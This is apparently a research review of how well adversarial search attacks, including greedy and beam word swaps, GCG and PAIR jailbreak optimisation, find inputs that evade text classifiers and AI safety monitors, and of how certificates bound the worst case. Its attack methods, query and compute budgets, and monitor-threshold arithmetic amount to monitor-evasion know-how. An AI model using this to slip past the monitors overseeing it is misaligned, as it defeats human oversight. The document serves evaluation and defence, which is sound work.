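Greedy search can do well even when γ is low. Das and Kempe studied the problem of choosing a few variables that together best predict another, such as using crime and tax rates to predict house prices. They chose at most eight variables from at most 30, so that they could find the true optimum by exhaustive search. On the real data, γ was below 0.4 in most cases, which guarantees less than about 33% of the optimum, yet greedy search was optimal or close to it.

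One reason is that the worst pair of sets determines γ, even if greedy search never reaches that pair or could gain little from it. Das and Kempe recalculated γ without the sets that would improve the current result by no more than 20%. If the best remaining improvement is that small, greedy search has already reached at least 83% of the optimum. The recalculated values were all about 0.8 or higher.

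Something similar may happen with attacks on classifiers. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (2019) shows by counterexample that its objective for attacking image classifiers isn't submodular. Greedy search still did about as well as a standard gradient-guided attack, and a local search that could undo earlier choices did slightly better. However, the standard attack isn't the worst case, so the comparison can't show how far all three methods fell short of it.

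### Noisy scores

Some monitors give different scores to the same text on different runs, for example because they sample a written judgement. Greedy search may then choose a change whose score improved only by chance. Lei and colleagues had this problem with their convolutional network, where the effect of changing one word could be too small to distinguish from the dropout noise. They suggest that this partly explains why their method, which can change five words per round, worked better on that network than changing one word at a time.

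If every measured score is within δ of the true one, greedy search may pick a change whose true gain is up to 2δ below the best available. Over m steps, this lowers the guaranteed fall by at most 2mδ, which is 0.20 for ten changes and δ = 0.01. Without noise, if greedy search lowers the score by 0.30, the best attack can lower it by at most 0.47. With this noise, that limit rises to (0.30 + 0.20)/0.632 = 0.79, so the guarantee no longer rules out a fall of 0.60.

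To rule out evasion in this example, the evaluator needs δ below about 0.004. Averaging repeated queries helps, but reducing random error tenfold takes 100 queries per text instead of one.

Small violations of diminishing returns weaken greedy search's guarantee much as noise does. Bian and colleagues describe a result by Krause and others for functions in which a change can gain up to ε more when added to a larger set than to a smaller one. For m changes, the usual guarantee then weakens by at most mε. In the BERT example, the gains differed by 0.0257. Even if no violation were larger and the objective were monotone, the guarantee could weaken by 0.26 over ten changes. If greedy search then achieved a fall of 0.30, the guarantee would cap the largest possible fall at 0.88.

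### Yes-or-no outputs and thresholds

If the attacker sees only "flagged" or "not flagged", their result is 0 for every flagged text and 1 for every text that evades the monitor. When evasion takes at least two changes, each change alone gains 0 but the right combination gains 1, so γ = 0 and the guarantee disappears, even if the monitor's underlying score has perfectly diminishing returns. An evaluator who tests a monitor only through its decisions therefore can't use a failed greedy search to bound the worst case, and should ask for the scores.

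Even with full access to a submodular score, the general theorem guarantees only 63.2% of the largest possible fall in the score, which may not be enough for the attack to succeed. For the monitor that gives a message 0.90 and flags anything above 0.30, the score must fall by 0.60. Greedy search is guaranteed to achieve this only if the best attack lowers the score by at least 0.60/0.632 = 0.95. The score can't fall by more than 0.90, so the theorem can't guarantee that greedy search will get this message past the monitor.

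The effect on a reported success rate can be extreme. Suppose that on every message in a test set, the best attack achieves a fall of 0.60 and greedy search achieves 0.55, which is 92% of the worst case. If the threshold for success lies between those two values, greedy search has an ASR of 0%, while the best attack has an ASR of 100%.

### Can anyone measure γ for a monitor?

Calculating γ exactly is usually infeasible. *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics* (2017) gives the number of conditions to check as around 2^(2n) for n elements. For a text with 20 changeable positions, that is about a trillion conditions, and checking each one requires finding the best substitutes for several sets of positions.

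Bian and colleagues used a version that needs less computation because it considers only the sets greedy search passes through, and even then they worked with at most 14 elements. At each step, this version compares the current set with every set of m positions. For ten changes in a 20-word text, there are 184,756 such sets. One of them is the best attack, so an evaluator who could do this calculation would already know the worst case and wouldn't need γ.

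Sampling takes much less computation, but it can make the cap on attacks too low, which is the dangerous direction for an error. This happens because γ is the minimum ratio over all pairs of sets, so a sample that misses the worst pair can overstate it. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, which may contain the closest existing measurement. They built language model prompts out of short pieces of instruction and estimated γ for the resulting performance. The estimate was close to 1, but adding a piece could lower performance, so the objective wasn't monotone and the guarantee doesn't strictly apply.

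*KITE* (2025), a method for choosing which worked examples to include in a prompt, also estimates γ by sampling. The estimates were mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, with a low of 0.395. But KITE's objective is a formula computed from numerical representations of text, not the output of a language model. A limited literature search found no measurement of γ for a monitor.

The alternative is to prove a lower limit on γ from the monitor's structure. *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) takes a related approach, using weak submodularity theory to connect how easily an attacker can fool a classifier with how regular the classifier is. It also presents an attack with provable performance. The attack uses orthogonal matching pursuit, a relative of greedy search that avoids testing the full effect of every candidate. For variable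 selection, Das and Kempe prove a weaker guarantee for this method than for ordinary greedy search.

Limits of this kind need strong assumptions about the function. Bian and colleagues cite one by Elenberg and others for problems with continuous inputs, where γ is at least the function's minimum curvature divided by its maximum curvature. A ReLU network is linear over whole regions, so its minimum curvature is 0, which makes the ratio 0 and the limit useless.

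Evaluators can still use sampling to expose a false cap. A text of 20 words with five substitutes each has 100 versions with one change and 4,750 with two. Scoring them all takes about five seconds at a thousand queries per second. If changing any two words together lowers the score by much more than changing them separately, γ is low and the evaluator should discard the simple cap. This test would catch the monitor with two detectors, but it would miss one with three detectors that each require a separate change, because no pair of changes would lower the score at all.

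## How do greedy, beam and gradient-guided attacks compare at the same budget?

When each word has a short list of permitted substitutes, beam search usually beats greedy search by a few percentage points but uses several times as many queries. On modern language models, where the attacker can often insert any text, the best published algorithms use gradients to pick candidates and then check them directly. In both settings, the search space can matter more than the algorithm.

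### How the query count grows

Yoo and colleagues report how fast each algorithm's query count grows with text length. The table shows rough maximum counts calculated from these rates for texts with five substitutes per word. "Ranked greedy" is the variant that first ranks the words by importance.

| Algorithm | Growth with the number of words W | 20 words | 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy | W | 120 | 600 |
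| Greedy | W² | 1,050 | 25,250 |
| Beam (b = 8) | 8W² | 7,700 | 198,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | none | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Particle swarm | W | 120,000 | 600,000 |

When a text is five times as long, ranked greedy search needs 5 times as many queries, and plain greedy search needs 24 times as many. The genetic algorithm needs the same number as before because it tries substitutes for only one word per round in each of its 60 altered texts. Particle swarm tries substitutes for every word in all 60 texts, so it needs more queries as the text gets longer.

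### Ten algorithms on the same word swaps

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on 1,000 Yelp reviews and 500 film reviews. They also attacked BERT on 1,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other. This makes five combinations of classifier and dataset.

They attacked each pair in three search spaces. The first takes substitute words from a word embedding, which represents words as lists of numbers so that similar words are close together. The second uses WordNet, a database of English synonyms, and the third uses HowNet, a database that breaks words down into basic units of meaning. Automatic checks then remove substitutes that change the part of speech or seem to change the meaning too much.

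The table gives the results for BERT on Yelp reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Algorithm | Embedding | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked greedy, random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranked greedy, by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) |
| Ranked greedy, by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
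| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam (b = 8) | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

With the embedding, beam search gains 3.2 percentage points over greedy search but uses almost seven times as many queries. Particle swarm gains 7.7 points over greedy search with 25 times as many queries. Ranking the words by gradient loses 6.3 points but uses about a fifteenth of the queries. These counts exclude queries used on reviews that the search failed to flip, so attacking 1,000 reviews takes more queries than the counts suggest.

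The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of classifier, dataset and search space, and it had a higher success rate in only one.

Gradients helped ranked greedy search surprisingly little. Ranking words by gradient beat a random order by 3.3 points with the embedding, but made almost no difference with WordNet. With HowNet substitutes, gradient ranking did much worse than a random order when BERT was classifying sentence pairs (68.4% against 82.6%). Yoo and colleagues found that ranking words by deleting or masking them, which needs only the model's scores, did at least as well as gradient ranking in 12 of the 15 combinations.

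Each search in the table ran until it succeeded or reached its own stopping point, so the table doesn't compare algorithms at the same budget. Yoo and colleagues also measured success under query caps, up to 20,000 for Yelp and 3,000 for the other datasets. On both kinds of review, ranked greedy search succeeded most often at low caps, but plain greedy and beam search did better as the cap rose. At the very lowest caps, ranking by gradient or at random worked best, because ranking by deletion uses one query per word before the attack changes anything. The population-based methods succeeded less often.

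The sentence pairs were an exception. These texts are short, so plain greedy search is already fast and spending queries on ranking often didn't help. An evaluator choosing an algorithm therefore needs to know the budget and the typical input length.

### Changing the search space made a bigger difference

Switching from the embedding to HowNet raised greedy search's success rate on the Yelp reviews by 53.7 points. Within any of the three search spaces, the best and worst algorithms differed by at most 24.3 points.

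For all five pairs of classifier and dataset, the worst algorithm with WordNet or HowNet beat the best algorithm with the embedding. Changing words in a random order with more substitutes to choose from worked better than running particle swarm with fewer.

An evaluator with spare computing power may therefore learn more from widening the search space than from replacing greedy search with beam search. But the extra successes count only if the altered texts are valid. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, point out that synonym lists often don't account for which sense of a word a text uses, and that automatic constraints don't solve this problem very well. Some of the reviews whose classification greedy search changed with HowNet substitutes may no longer have their original meaning.

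### When random choices are good enough

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) seems to contradict the case for better algorithms. The researchers attacked BERT on the film reviews and sentence pairs using very simple rules. One rule goes through the words in random order, tries one random substitute for each and keeps it if the score improves. Another always tries the permitted substitute farthest from the original word in the embedding space. A third keeps making random changes until the label flips or it reaches a limit.

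The table shows their results for film reviews, with the average number of queries in brackets. The constraints are the ones Yoo and colleagues used with the embedding. Without them, any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours can replace it.

| Algorithm | With constraints | Without constraints | Words changed without constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.5% (5) | 68.3% (12) | 51% |
| Farthest substitute | 12.3% (5) | 78.3% (11) | 27% |
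| Repeated random | 17.3% (15) | 98.7% (16) | 38% |
| Greedy | 20.6% (35) | 100% (1,112) | 9% |
| Beam (b = 8) | 21.8% (175) | 100% (2,504) | 9% |

Berger and colleagues explain the results under constraints by counting the available substitutes. The average word in the embedding has only 0.72 neighbours that are similar enough, and further checks remove some of those. Among words with at least one such neighbour, the average is 2.63.

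When few words in a text have substitutes, an evaluator can test every altered version and doesn't need a search algorithm. For example, if five words in a 20-word text have three substitutes each and the rest have none, there are only 4^5 − 1 = 1,023 altered versions. Checking them all would take about a second at a thousand queries per second.

Without constraints, so many changes flip the label that the algorithms again look alike. However, the random rule changed about half the words, without any check that the review still expressed the same opinion. If a review has gone from positive to negative, the new label is correct. The repeated random rule also had an unfair advantage because, unlike the other algorithms, it could change the same word more than once.

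The two studies don't really conflict. With the embedding and its constraints, Yoo and colleagues also found little difference between algorithms on film reviews, where success rates ranged from 17.0% to 21.8%. Their algorithms differed most with HowNet substitutes, a search space between the two extremes. There, greedy search succeeded on 78.6% of the film reviews, while the version that ranks words by deletion succeeded on only 53.6%. Berger and colleagues didn't test that space.

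A benchmark can therefore make a weak algorithm look as good as a strong one when versions that evade the monitor are either very rare or very common. To show that an algorithm is strong, an evaluator needs test cases on which weaker algorithms fail and stronger ones succeed.

### Gradients work better with direct checks

Experiments by Lei and colleagues appear to show a much larger benefit from gradients. The researchers tested a convolutional classifier with attacks that could change up to 20% of the words. The pure gradient method chooses substitutes using a linear approximation, without checking their real effect. Their own method uses gradients to choose up to five words, then tries combinations of substitutes for those words on the classifier itself.

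| Dataset | Pure gradient | Greedy | Gradient-guided greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake and real news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Spam email | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The gradient-guided method also took about a quarter as long to run as greedy search. On news, it succeeded on 39.7% of articles when it could change 5% of the words, a higher rate than greedy search achieved when it could change 20%.

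Two differences between the methods could explain this result. Lei and colleagues' method uses gradients and changes several words together, while ordinary greedy search changes one word at a time without gradients. The experiment did not include a version that changes five words together without using gradients to choose them, so it can't show how much the gradients contributed.

They attribute part of the gap to dropout noise, which can hide the gain from a single word and so favours the joint changes. A monitor with no randomness wouldn't have this noise, so greedy search might do better against it than these figures suggest.

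The pure gradient method's poor results are easier to interpret, because gradients only roughly estimate the effect of replacing a word. Roth and colleagues describe a hybrid approach that uses gradients to shortlist candidates and then measures each one's actual effect. This approach has become standard in attacks on language models.

### Counting operations instead of queries

Many attacks on language models add a short string of tokens (words or parts of words) to a request and search for the string that best produces the output the attacker wants. Attackers usually measure progress by the loss, which falls as the target output becomes more likely.

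Greedy, beam and gradient-guided attacks use such different amounts of compute per query or step that comparing them by either count would be unfair. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. A model with N parameters uses about 2NL FLOPs to read L tokens, and computing the gradient takes about 4NL more.

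Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known gradient-guided attack on language models, combines gradient guidance with greedy search. At each step, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, tests a sample of them on the model and keeps the best. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested 128 candidates per step, so checking candidates took almost all the compute and the gradient took about 2%.

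Researchers compared GCG with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. Against a model with 7 billion parameters, GCG took an average of about 400 trillion FLOPs to reach a 50% success rate, and PAIR took 39 trillion. Against a model with 0.5 billion parameters, GCG took 20 trillion and PAIR took 15.5 trillion. GCG needs much less compute against a small target, but PAIR's compute falls less because it still has to run the same 7-billion-parameter attacker. The comparison provides little evidence about large budgets, because each attack had at most ten steps and the original version of GCG runs for 500.

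"One attempt" can mean very different amounts of work. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10^14 FLOPs, about 87 times as many as generating another 256-token answer. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for testing language models, therefore counts the work of finding a prompt separately from that of sampling answers to it.

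Running time is no better as a common measure, because it depends on how the attack is programmed. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) ran two implementations of GCG for 500 steps with the same settings. Both implementations reached similar losses, but one averaged about 60 minutes and the other about 149.

### The ranking on language models

Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 algorithms on four language models with 8 to 26 billion parameters. Each run was limited to 3 × 10^17 FLOPs, roughly what one full run of GCG uses. They used 15 harmful requests with three random starting points each, which gave 180 cases across the four models, and ranked the algorithms in each case by the lowest loss they reached.

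Two variants of GCG ranked best. PAL, which samples candidates slightly differently, had an average rank of about 3 out of 14, and MAC, which averages gradients over successive steps, had about 3.5. GCG itself had about 4.5. PAL's lead over GCG was statistically significant but MAC's was not, because the threshold was a difference of about 1.5.

HotFlip, which follows the gradient without checking the real loss, came last by a significant margin, and beam search was near the bottom. The pure gradient method also did poorly in Lei and colleagues' experiments.

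Most surprisingly, RAL, a version of PAL that replaces the gradient with random numbers, had an average rank of about 5, which is statistically indistinguishable from GCG's. An attacker who can't compute gradients but can see how the loss changes may therefore do about as well as one using standard GCG. PAL's lead over RAL suggests that gradients help, though the two methods also tested different numbers of candidates per step.

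Ben-Tov and Sharif found a similar order when they attacked embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. They also found a correlation of 0.90 between the ranking by loss and the ranking by how harmful the models' answers were. This is some evidence that a good algorithm stays good when the target changes, but a monitor's score is a different target from any of these.

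*Claudini* (2026) makes a broader comparison of 33 published algorithms, with a limit of 10^17 FLOPs. The attacker had to make a model produce ten random tokens, which have no meaning that a well-worded request could exploit. The table gives the average loss across five models for some of the algorithms, and a lower loss means a stronger attack.

| Algorithm | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Best published variant of GCG | 3.23 |
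| GCG with tuned settings | 3.26 |
| GCG | 4.43 |
| Genetic algorithm | 10.51 |
| Random search | 12.33 |
| Beam search | 13.58 |

Tuning alone would have moved GCG from eighth place to about second among the untuned algorithms. Researchers who carefully tune their own attack but run GCG with default settings could therefore report an improvement that has little to do with their algorithm.

### Does the old order survive?

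In the word-swap experiments, beam search generally beat greedy search when both had enough queries. In the language model comparisons, beam search did much worse than GCG, which keeps only one string at a time. Beam search's advantage therefore did not carry over, but the two sets of experiments used quite different kinds of beam search.

The beam search that Yoo and colleagues tested starts from a complete text and can change any word at each step. The newer versions build a string from left to right, choosing tokens that a language model rates as likely, and never change an earlier token. They also stop when the string is complete, and in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison they had used less than a tenth of the budget by then.

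Stopping early doesn't fully explain beam search's poor results, because it still came fifth from last when *Claudini* restarted it until the budget ran out. Neither comparison varied the number of partial solutions while keeping everything else the same. They show that building a string from left to right works badly at these budgets, but not whether a version of GCG that kept eight strings would beat one that kept a single string.

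The search spaces also differ greatly in size. A word-swap attack can score every one-word change because each word has only a few substitutes. If an attacker can instead put any of 100,000 tokens in each of 20 positions, plain greedy search has to score 2 million candidates before making its first change. For an 8-billion-parameter model and 100-token inputs, that would take about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOPs, more than ten times Ben-Tov and Sharif's limit for a whole run. The attacker therefore has to choose which candidates to test, and gradients are one way to do so.

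The older finding that how the attacks rank depends on the budget does hold up. When Ben-Tov and Sharif recalculated their ranking at a third of the full budget, its correlation with the full-budget ranking was 0.98, but at a thirtieth it was only 0.58. Beam search looked better at small budgets because it quickly reached a fairly low loss, then stopped improving. PAL came first at every budget they checked.

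### The search space again

*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) seems to reverse the order of GCG and random search. Across ten language models, random search succeeded on 89% of requests on average, GCG on 28% and beam search on 10%. Boreiko and colleagues counted FLOPs for every attack, and random search had the best combination of success rate and compute.

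However, random search also used its own prompt template, which placed the request and the string inside a longer handwritten text, while GCG only added a string to the end of the request. Ben-Tov and Sharif later tested this template separately and found that most of random search's success came from the template rather than the search. When *Claudini* removed the template, random search did far worse than GCG. As with the word swaps, much of the apparent advantage came from a different search space rather than a better algorithm.

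*AdversariaLLM* warns that the constraints in some toolboxes also allow token sequences that typed text can't produce, because the tokenizer would split the same characters into different tokens. An attack that uses such a sequence may succeed in a test but be impossible for a user who can only send text.

### A ranking has no fixed endpoint

An average rank shows how often one attack did better than another, but not how close either came to the worst case. The best of 14 algorithms would have the same rank whether it found nearly every evading input or only a small share of them.

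Particle swarm flipped 47.2% of the Yelp reviews with the embedding, more than any other algorithm. That figure is a lower limit on the share that could be flipped, because a better search might flip many of the remaining reviews. An evaluator can raise the limit by counting a text as evadable if any of several algorithms succeeds on it, since different algorithms may succeed on different texts.

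Similar results from different search algorithms are only weak evidence that no search could do better. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular, which would explain why greedy search did nearly as well as beam search. But the two would also perform similarly if both missed the same evading texts. This could easily happen when evasion requires several changes that work only in combination, as with the two-detector monitor.

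*Claudini* shows that the top-ranked attack can be far from the best possible one. On one of its models, the best published algorithm reached an average loss of about 4. An AI agent working on the same task noticed that the attacker's string was long enough to contain the target, and started the search from the target itself, which reduced the loss to 0.04.

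## How far do attacks fall short when the true worst case can be computed?

On small text problems, researchers can try every permitted edit and see what an attack missed. Attacks have overstated a classifier's worst-case accuracy by between almost nothing and 49 percentage points. The largest error was for a classifier trained against the same attack. Mathematical certificates can put an upper limit on the error for some problems that are too big to enumerate, but they don't yet cover large language model monitors facing freely reworded requests.

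### Bounds from both sides

An attack's ASR is a lower bound on the share of inputs that have an evading version. A certificate is a proof that no permitted version of a particular input evades the monitor, so the share of inputs without a certificate is an upper bound on that same share. The greedy caps described earlier are certificates when the score has diminishing returns, a condition the methods below don't need.

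Most of the experiments report accuracy instead of ASR, so a weak attack makes the figure too high rather than too low. The true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy, which is the share of texts that a classifier provably labels correctly in every permitted version, and at most the attacked accuracy, which is the share it still labels correctly after an attack.

### Checking every version

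In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) trained small convolutional networks to label film-review sentences as positive or negative and to sort news articles by topic. The attacker could replace either characters with their neighbours on the keyboard or words with synonyms, making up to three changes per review sentence and two per news article. The attack was HotFlip, the gradient method that came last in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. Huang and colleagues then ran the classifiers on every permitted version, up to 1.4 million for a single sentence.

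| Text and edits | Training | Accuracy on original text | After HotFlip | True worst case | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 26.2 |
| | Against HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 49.1 |
| | For certification | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 0.0 |
| Reviews, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% | 1.5 |
| | Against HotFlip | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% | 2.2 |
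| | For certification | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% | 0.7 |
| News, characters | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% | 10.3 |
| | Against HotFlip | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% | 3.9 |
| | For certification | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% | 0.0 |

For models with ordinary training, the gap between HotFlip's result and the true worst case was wider in the larger search spaces. The gap was small for synonym substitutions, which gave at most 5,136 versions of a sentence.

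The attack also ranked the classifiers wrongly. On character edits to reviews, the classifier trained against HotFlip got 74.9% right under HotFlip, slightly more than the 73.1% for the one trained for certification. In the true worst case, the first classifier's accuracy was only 25.8%, while the second's was 73.1%.

### Training against an attack weakens the test

The same figures give a rough estimate of attack power, the probability that a search finds an evading input when one exists. Character edits to reviews could lower the ordinary classifier's accuracy by 69.5 points, from 79.8% to 10.3%. HotFlip lowered it by 43.3 points, so its power was about 62%. Against the classifier trained on HotFlip, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 of a possible 53.2 points, a power of about 8%.

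*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) compares HotFlip with full enumeration in nine more search spaces, which combine edits such as deleting a character and hitting a neighbouring key. The same calculation gives HotFlip a power of 29% to 77% against ordinary classifiers and 13% to 53% against classifiers trained on HotFlip, with a drop in all nine spaces. After this training, the percentage-point gap between accuracy under HotFlip and accuracy under full enumeration shrank on news, because training had removed most of the failures, but widened on reviews. In the worst result, accuracy was 70.4% under HotFlip and 33.4% under full enumeration.

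This matters for developers who retrain a monitor on successful attacks and then run the same attack again. The second result will probably look better, but part of the improvement may come from the attack having become worse at finding the monitor's remaining failures. An evaluator who has measured an attack's power on one monitor shouldn't assume it has the same power against the retrained version.

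Some attacks come very close to the true worst case. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) tested an attack called Charmer on classifiers that read text one character at a time. The attacker could insert, delete or replace one character, which gave up to 85,686 versions of a news article. Across 12 combinations of dataset and training method, accuracy under Charmer was at most 0.17 points above the true worst-case accuracy. However, one edit is an easy case, because there are no combinations of edits for the attack to miss. With two edits, checking every version took too long, so nobody knows how close Charmer came.

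### Stronger attacks when enumeration is impossible

An input soon has too many versions to enumerate. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* gives the example of a 300-character string, which has about 20 billion versions when up to four deletions and one neighbouring-key typo are allowed. When evaluators can't check every version, they can only compare attacks with each other.

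Ivgi and Berant (2021), in *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, attacked a BERT classifier on full-length film reviews, which had an average of 2.27 × 10^64 permitted versions each. Each attack could make up to 2,000 queries per review. The classifier labelled 93.4% of the original reviews correctly.

| Attack | Attacked accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random sampling | 73.1% |
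| TextFooler | 70.2% |
| Genetic algorithm | 54.1% |
| Best-first search | 49.9% |

TextFooler is a greedy attack that sets the order of its changes at the start. Best-first search keeps every partly changed version it has scored, so it can return to an earlier one when the current one turns out badly. An evaluator who used only TextFooler would have overstated the classifier's robustness by at least 20 points. In their main evaluation, Ivgi and Berant counted a review as robust only if it survived both attacks, which lowered measured robustness to 41.2%, though true robustness could be much lower.

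### How interval bound propagation works

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can cover an enormous search space without testing each edited input. It replaces each number the network computes with a range that must contain that number under any permitted edit. If the whole range for the final score is above the threshold, no permitted edit evades the monitor.

Suppose a monitor reads two words, represents them by the numbers a and b, and flags the text if the score 2a − b is above 0.5. The first word has a = 0.8, and its substitutes have a = 0.6 and a = 0.9. The second word has b = 0.5, and its substitutes have b = 0.2 and b = 0.4.

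1. Find the range for each word. Here a is between 0.6 and 0.9, and b is between 0.2 and 0.5.
2. Find the lowest possible score. The weight on a is positive, so use the lowest a. The weight on b is negative, so use the highest b. The result is 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.7.
3. Find the highest possible score by doing the opposite. The result is 2 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6.

The lowest score is above 0.5, so the monitor flags all nine versions of the text. With 100 words, the method would still need only one lower and one upper calculation.

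For a layer that computes Wx + c from inputs between l and u, the general rule is

lower bound = W⁺l + W⁻u + c,
upper bound = W⁺u + W⁻l + c,

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. An activation function that never decreases, such as ReLU, simply applies to both ends of the range. The resulting ranges become the inputs to the next layer.

IBP's answer in the example is exact, but on real networks it loses precision in two ways. First, a network usually represents a word as hundreds of numbers, and IBP gives each number a separate range. If a word is (1, 0) and its only substitute is (0, 1), the ranges also allow (0, 0) and (1, 1), which match no word. A monitor that adds the two numbers always gets 1, but IBP reports a range from 0 to 2.

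Later layers add more slack. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds these results, the sum is 2x₁, which is also between −2 and 2. IBP ignores that both results depend on the same inputs, so it reports a range from −4 to 4, twice the true width.

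### Certificates for word substitutions

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues used IBP on film reviews in which the attacker could replace every word with a similar one, giving the median review 10^31 versions. They compared the certificates with a genetic attack on 1,000 reviews. The table gives the results for a convolutional network.

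| Training | After genetic attack | Certified | Room for the truth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% | 7.8 |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2% | 0.3% | 34.9 |
| For certification | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8 |

For the last classifier, the evaluator knows the worst case to within a percentage point without checking every version. For the second, the true accuracy could be 35% or close to zero. A loose certificate, a weak attack, or both could explain the gap.

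Training for certification minimises a weighted combination of the network's ordinary error and IBP's upper bound on its worst-case error, so the network learns weights that make IBP's bound tight. This training lowered accuracy on the original reviews from 89% to 81%, but certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, compared with more than three hours for the genetic attack.

The tiny gap on the certified classifier is weak evidence that the genetic attack is strong in general. Jia and colleagues found that the attack either fooled this classifier by changing a couple of words or failed. Certified training had almost eliminated the errors that take many word changes to trigger. A search is most likely to miss those errors, and an ordinary monitor may still have them.

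### Certificates for insertions and deletions

IBP needs texts of a fixed length, so in its basic form it can't handle inserted or deleted characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues instead calculate the most that a single character edit can change the classifier's margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. If the margin is 2.5 and one edit can change it by at most 1, no two edits can change the label.

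For each dataset, the table shows results for the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy. The certified figure for one edit is the better of the results from the new method and from a version of IBP adapted to insertions and deletions. Only the new method works for two edits.

| Dataset | One edit: attacked | One edit: true | One edit: certified | Two edits: attacked | Two edits: certified |
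|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 62.2% | 62.1% | 38.8% | 46.5% | 13.9% |
| Review sentences | 48.8% | 48.8% | 16.1% | 30.7% | 0.7% |
| Fake and real news | 86.7% | 86.7% | 85.3% | 76.0% | 68.7% |
| Full film reviews | 67.4% | 67.4% | 61.5% | 59.8% | 5.9% |

With one edit, the attack was almost exact and the certificates were up to 33 points too low. An evaluator who saw only a wide gap between attack and certificate couldn't have known which was inaccurate. The classifiers were also very simple, with a single convolutional layer. On review sentences, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy but no certificates, while the certifiable versions reached 63% to 67%.

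Randomised smoothing gives certificates for much larger models because it needs only their outputs. In one version, the system makes many copies of a text, deletes each token at random with a fixed probability, and flags the text if the monitor flags most of the copies. Suppose the deletion rate is 90% and the monitor flags 85% of the copies. If an attacker replaces three tokens, all three are deleted from 0.9³ = 72.9% of the copies, so the attacker can affect only the other 27.1%. The monitor still flags at least 57.9% of the copies, which is a majority. The same calculation guarantees a majority after four replacements but not after five.

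Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) used random synonym substitutions in *SAFER* to certify BERT's robustness, which they describe as a first for a system of that size. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses random deletions to certify against a limited number of insertions, deletions and replacements. *AdaptDel* (2025) extends this approach to variable deletion rates.

These certificates apply to the whole voting system rather than to the original monitor. They hold with high probability, not certainty, because the system samples the copies. Each decision also takes many queries. A monitor that receives only a tenth of each text might miss subtle harm, so an operator would also need to check the smoothed system's accuracy and false alarms on ordinary text.

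### Exact answers for image classifiers

Researchers can also calculate the exact worst case for some small image classifiers. The attacker usually looks for the smallest change to the pixels that alters the label. The size of the change an attack finds is an upper limit on the size of the smallest one, because a better attack might find a smaller change.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) used a verifier called Reluplex to find the smallest changes to an image that would make a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons mistake one handwritten digit for another. The test used ten images, each with the nine other digits as targets, which gave 90 cases. Reluplex finished 38 of them when the size of a change was measured by the largest change to any pixel. In those 38 cases, a strong gradient attack found changes that were on average within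 about 12% of the smallest possible size.

In many cases, the attack missed by more than the average. The smallest change that worked was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, because the attack had settled on a solution that no small adjustment could improve. Restarting from random nearby points didn't help much. If the attack did badly at getting an image classified as one digit, it often did badly with that image for other digits too.

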